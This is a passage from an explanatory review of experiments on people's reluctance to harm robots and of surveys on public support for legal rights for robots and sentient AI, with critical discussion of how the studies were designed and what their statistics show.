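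2. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder and protested in a synthetic voice, with lines such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage."
3. If the participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue, up to three times.

When Bartneck and Hu repeated one version of Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim, all 20 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts, although they seemed to pity the robot. In Milgram's own run of that version, 40% did. The comparison is rough because Milgram's volunteers lived in another country decades earlier. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the robot experiment.

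In a second experiment, 25 students played with a small crawling robot for three minutes, guiding it with a flashlight. The experimenter then told them that the robot was not intelligent enough, handed them a hammer and asked them to kill it. All 25 robots ended up damaged, although several students objected, with remarks such as "The robot is innocent". Most of the students on the usable recordings giggled or laughed, which Bartneck and Hu interpret as a sign of discomfort.

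Bartneck and Hu set some robots to follow the light well and others to follow it badly. Students hit the "stupid" robots about three times as often as the "smart" ones. This could mean that they were reluctant to hurt a smarter robot, but they may also have thought it was more expensive, or tried to destroy it with a single blow out of mercy. Measuring how long students hesitated before the first blow might have helped decide between these explanations, but a camera fault lost the sound from two thirds of the sessions.

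Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, measured the hesitation of 101 people asked to hit a Hexbug Nano, an insect-like toy robot, with a mallet. Some first read that the robot was called Frank, that he liked to play and that his favourite colour was red. Others read about things that had happened to the robot, which was called only "this object", and the rest read nothing.

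People waited an average of 5.4 seconds before striking Frank, 6.1 seconds before striking the nameless robot with a history, and 3.5 seconds before striking the robot with no story. The name was evidently not essential to the delay. The difference between each story and no story was only just significant, and only on a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach. Whether the robot had been moving made no significant difference overall. The stories had their clearest effect when the robot had been still, with people waiting 6.5 seconds if they had heard a story and 2.6 seconds if they had not.

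Darling and colleagues also gave all participants a standard empathy questionnaire, and people who tend to feel more concern for others hesitated longer (6.4 seconds against 3.6). Participants may have paused because it is odd to read about a toy's favourite colour and then be told to smash it, but confusion alone would not explain this difference. The delay is good evidence of reluctance, though someone can hesitate for a few seconds and still hit the robot.

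These results seem to conflict. Bartneck concluded with Hu that people are less concerned about abusing robots than about abusing humans, and later, with Keijsers, that they judge the two equally immoral. But the participants were in different situations. Those who rated the spoof were judging strangers who bullied a robot for fun, and they could disapprove without any consequences for themselves. In the laboratory, a researcher gave participants a scientific reason for the harm and plainly had the right to permit it. Many people would obey in that situation while disliking what they were doing, and would still think it wrong for a bully to strike the same blow. People can pity the robot in either case, since pity doesn't depend on deciding whether the act is right or wrong.

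In one test from Marieke Wieringa's doctoral research, which she defended in 2024, participants could spend time on a boring task or shorten it by shaking a robot. Most participants readily shook a silent robot but chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds, according to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*. Unlike a rating scale, the test measured whether people would give up time to avoid shaking a robot. They may have done so to spare the robot, or to avoid the noise and their own guilt.

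## Surveys on whether robots should have rights

People who are unwilling to mistreat a robot may still think it has no rights, so researchers have also asked about rights directly. In September 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 353 American adults who had used an AI tool for mental-health or emotional support whether AI should have legal rights. According to Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights*, 38% thought that some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, such as protections and obligations. Another 8% thought that advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, 34% wanted no legal rights for AI however capable it became, and 20% were not sure.

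The margin of error is 6.8 percentage points, too wide to show whether limited rights are really more popular than none. The respondents, a minority of the 1,519 adults in Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), were people who confide in a chatbot, and they may find it easier than most to imagine that an AI has interests. The limited-rights answer also combines rights with obligations, so someone who only wants AI systems to pay for the damage they cause could choose it.

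The poll did not ask about robots or abuse. Two older surveys did, and took the rights one at a time.

### Which rights people accept

For *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, de Graaf and colleagues surveyed 200 Americans in April 2020 and added 97 people in the EU and 142 from Asia in May 2021. The 439 respondents rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they opposed or favoured each of 20 rights for robots. The 2021 version of the paper, which covers only the Americans, gives the full wording of the rights, such as the right to "vote for public officials" or to "access energy to recharge themselves".

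Respondents also rated how convincing 21 abilities, such as experiencing pain, would be as reasons for granting robots rights if robots had them. Finally, they said what they expected future robots to be capable of.

De Graaf and colleagues then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If people who favour votes for robots usually favour property for robots too, and people who oppose one usually oppose the other, the method puts voting and property together. It sorted 19 of the 20 rights into two groups and left out the pursuit of happiness, which fitted neither group well:

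- **Sociopolitical rights** (13 items) include voting, standing for election, owning property, fair wages, crossing borders and making one's own decisions.
- **Functional rights** (6 items) include energy, updates, developing new capabilities, processing data and not being abused. The paper calls these "robot rights", which is confusing because all 20 are rights for robots.

The reasons also formed two groups, one mostly about cognition (language, learning, attention) and the other mostly about compassion (pain, feelings, conscience).

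De Graaf and colleagues report that about 80% of respondents agreed that robots should receive updates and energy, process the data they collect and not be abused. Support for sociopolitical rights was lower. The researchers also divided respondents into three groups by their opinions, and the two groups more favourable to rights made up 79% of the total. The 80% figure may be the combined size of these two groups, and is probably not a count of the people who favoured each right.

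Protection from abuse is an odd item to group with a machine's technical needs. De Graaf and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought of abuse as damage to other people's property. They also acknowledge that people may have read the functional items as operating requirements, in which case agreeing that a robot has a "right" to energy means little more than agreeing that it needs charging. Factor analysis can also group items just because nearly everyone accepts them, even if people accept them for different reasons. De Graaf and colleagues didn't ask respondents why they opposed abuse in particular, so the survey can't show which explanation is correct.

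The right "not to be terminated indefinitely" was grouped with the sociopolitical rights, which people were less willing to grant. Many respondents apparently thought it was wrong to abuse a robot but acceptable to shut it down permanently. Animal welfare laws similarly forbid cruelty to livestock but allow slaughter. However, a concern for property would produce the same pattern, since owners may scrap what they own.

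### Beliefs about what robots will be able to do

The three groups of respondents differed in what they expected of robots. (Their sizes add up to 437, two short of the full sample.)

| Group | Expectations of future robots | Willingness to grant sociopolitical rights | What predicted that willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 people, more often American | Will interact, think and feel | Highest | Believing that robots will think |
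| 245 people, more often Asian | Will interact and think, but probably not feel | Middle | Believing that robots will feel |
| 93 people, more often European and aged 55 or over | Will interact, but probably not think or feel | Lowest | Believing that robots will think, and finding this a good reason for rights |

Respondents therefore tended to base a robot's rights to vote, earn wages and own property on its inner capacities. Philosophers who hold the relational view reject this reasoning, but it seems to come naturally to the public. Support for functional rights depended on fewer beliefs about robots. In the group that leaned American, the only predictor of that support was the belief that robots will be able to interact with the world by moving, learning and talking.

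These patterns are fairly weak. The predictors explained between 14% and 41% of the differences in willingness within each group, and a correlation can't show that beliefs about robots cause support for rights. People who like the idea of robot rights might also be readier to believe that robots will feel. In the group that leaned American, people who found the cognition reasons more convincing were slightly less willing to grant sociopolitical rights. This looks like a chance result, because De Graaf and colleagues used stepwise regression, which keeps whichever predictors fit the data best and so easily picks up chance patterns. Küster and colleagues' experiment is also a reason for caution, since viewers were more protective of the harmed Atlas than of the harmed Spot but didn't rate Atlas as more conscious.

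The differences between continents deserve even less weight. All respondents came from online platforms that pay participants, and recruits from Europe and Asia had to pass an English test, which removed 72 of the 172 Europeans. More than a third of the remaining Europeans lived in Italy. About 65% of the whole sample had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost a quarter worked in computing or engineering. De Graaf and colleagues say it would be premature to interpret the differences as cultural.

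### Opposing cruelty without granting a right

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,270 American online workers about 11 rights for future robots and AI programs. Participants rated each right, read some information for about 90 seconds, and rated the rights again. On the scale below, −2 means "strongly disagree", 0 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 2 means "strongly agree".

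| Right | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruel treatment and punishment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| A nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
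| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

Protection from cruelty was the only right that participants favoured on average, and its score of 0.17 was much closer to neutral than to "somewhat agree". The right to life was almost the least popular, so these participants too distinguished between treating a robot cruelly and switching it off.

Lima and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to read statements that either used the word "right", such as "Robots should have the right against cruel punishment or treatment", or left it out. Support was at least 0.39 standard deviations lower when the statement used the word. They conclude that people find cruelty to robots and AI unacceptable but do not think that a right is a reasonable way to prevent it.

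Because participants were randomly assigned to see one version or the other, this is some of the most direct evidence that disapproving of mistreatment differs from supporting rights. However, "the right against cruel punishment" is awkward English, and some participants may have disliked the wording more than the idea. A general dislike of the word "right" is a less likely explanation, since explicitly mentioning a right made people more favourable to copyright and to pay.

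Other changes in wording altered what participants were agreeing to. They liked the right to life even less when it was worded as "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots". Under that wording, even owners could not switch off their own robots.

#### What the information changed

Each participant read one of four sets of cards about legal personhood, the status that allows something to hold legal rights and duties. Lima and colleagues measured how far each set moved opinion, in standard deviations:

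- Examples of non-human legal persons, such as corporations and New Zealand's Whanganui River: 0.44
- An explanation that legal persons need not be human: 0.28
- A description of scholars' disagreement over the requirements: 0.14
- Examples of people who have had fewer rights than others, such as slaves, women and children: 0.13

The examples of corporations and rivers raised support most for letting robots sue, enter contracts and hold assets, but didn't change support for protecting them from cruelty. This would make sense if people judge these legal powers and protection from cruelty on different grounds. Learning that a company can sign a contract without having feelings removes one objection to letting a robot sign one, but it doesn't give people a new reason to pity a robot.

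All the material favoured rights, so participants could easily have guessed how the researchers expected their opinions to change, and no group read something irrelevant for comparison. Lima and colleagues think it unlikely that such guesses affected the results because opinions shifted consistently in one direction, but that would also happen if participants were trying to please the researchers. The differences between the results for the four sets are better evidence that the content mattered. Even so, average opinion did not change from opposition to support for any right, and only 17% of the participants who had been opposed overall ended up in favour.

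#### Robots and AI programs

Half of the survey design asked about "robots" and half about "AI programs". The wording made no significant difference to opinions overall, except that participants were slightly more willing to let AI programs sue and be sued than to let robots do so. In the experiments, by contrast, a robot's body, movements and cries seemed to matter a lot. A survey statement gives people no body to look at, so those who answer "robots" and "AI programs" alike are probably judging an abstract idea of an intelligent machine. Their answers may not predict how they would react to seeing someone hit a robot.

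Researchers have begun to distinguish between kinds of AI. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes a study of how people see 14 AI entities and 12 others. The study's report, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), notes that people in earlier studies attributed little capacity for experience to AI, which would help to explain why most rights met with opposition.

### What Americans think about sentient AI

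The Sentience Institute, a research organisation concerned with the well-being of future digital minds, has tracked American opinion since 2021 with its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The survey's samples match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The first wave had 1,232 respondents (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*).

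Many of the questions concern sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. In the 2023 results, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for it. So at least about a third of respondents thought sentient AI deserves respect but did not support giving it legal rights. These questions were about AI that can already feel, so doubts about whether machines can feel don't explain the gap.

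Moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, note that ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to AI during that time. Asking the same questions in each wave makes the waves comparable, but what people picture when they answer may still change. Someone who pictured a film robot in 2021 may have pictured a chatbot in 2023.

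Support for banning the development of sentient AI has also grown, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Supporting a ban is consistent with wanting any sentient AI that does exist to be treated with respect. Some supporters may want to avoid creating a being that could suffer, though others are presumably more worried about risks to themselves.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in the 2024 wave, 4% of a representative sample of 1,099 Americans said they had witnessed robot abuse directly, and 13% said they had seen it in a GIF or other visual media. Most Americans who have a view on the subject must therefore have formed it without watching anything like the Boston Dynamics videos, or without thinking of them as abuse. In the same survey, 17% believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, and 38% were not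 sure.

Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, the platform that supplied de Graaf and colleagues' Asian respondents. The Prolific sample differed significantly on 82% of the items. It showed less moral concern for AI even though it was more liberal, and liberals were more favourable to rights than conservatives in Lima and colleagues' survey. Measured differences in background explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so reweighting an online sample is unlikely to correct that gap.

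This makes exact percentages from online samples hard to trust, but the order in which people rank rights may be more reliable. When Lima and colleagues repeated their survey with 164 people chosen to match the American population by gender, age and region, the ranking was very similar (a correlation of 0.86 before participants read the information). Support for the right against cruelty was also close to the online result.

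### Why the percentages vary so much

These surveys include the statements that robots should have the right to own property and that sentient AI deserves to be treated with respect. The first is about a specific legal power and leaves people to decide what robots are like, while the second specifies that the AI can feel and would grant it very little. Someone could consistently reject property rights for robots and accept respect for sentient AI.

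Surveys of law professors show a similar contrast. Martínez and Winter, in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, cite one in which just over 6% of more than 500 professors at leading American law schools counted any artificially intelligent beings as persons under the law. In another, just over a third of 500 professors from around the English-speaking world saw a reasonable legal basis for granting standing to sentient AI, if it existed. Standing, which allows a party to bring a case to court, is narrower than personhood, so the assumption of sentience may explain only part of the difference.

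Differences like these probably help explain why agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70% in the surveys that Harris and Anthis reviewed. The choice of respondents probably also matters, since transhumanists and students are unlikely to answer alike. Phrasing alone probably cannot produce so wide a range, because the largest wording effects that Lima and colleagues report are around half a standard deviation. If opinions follow a normal curve, a shift of that size would raise 9.4% agreement to about 20%.

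The results also depend on how surveys treat undecided people. Verasight's percentages include those who were not sure, while the AIMS percentages exclude anyone who answered "No opinion". Excluding the undecided from Verasight's poll would raise the share who favour at least limited rights from 46% to 57%.

People answer differently about present and future AIs. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, found that participants attributed more emotional capacity to future AIs than to current ones, and valued them more as feeling entities. Support for protecting future robots from abuse may therefore not extend to robots in use today, such as delivery robots.
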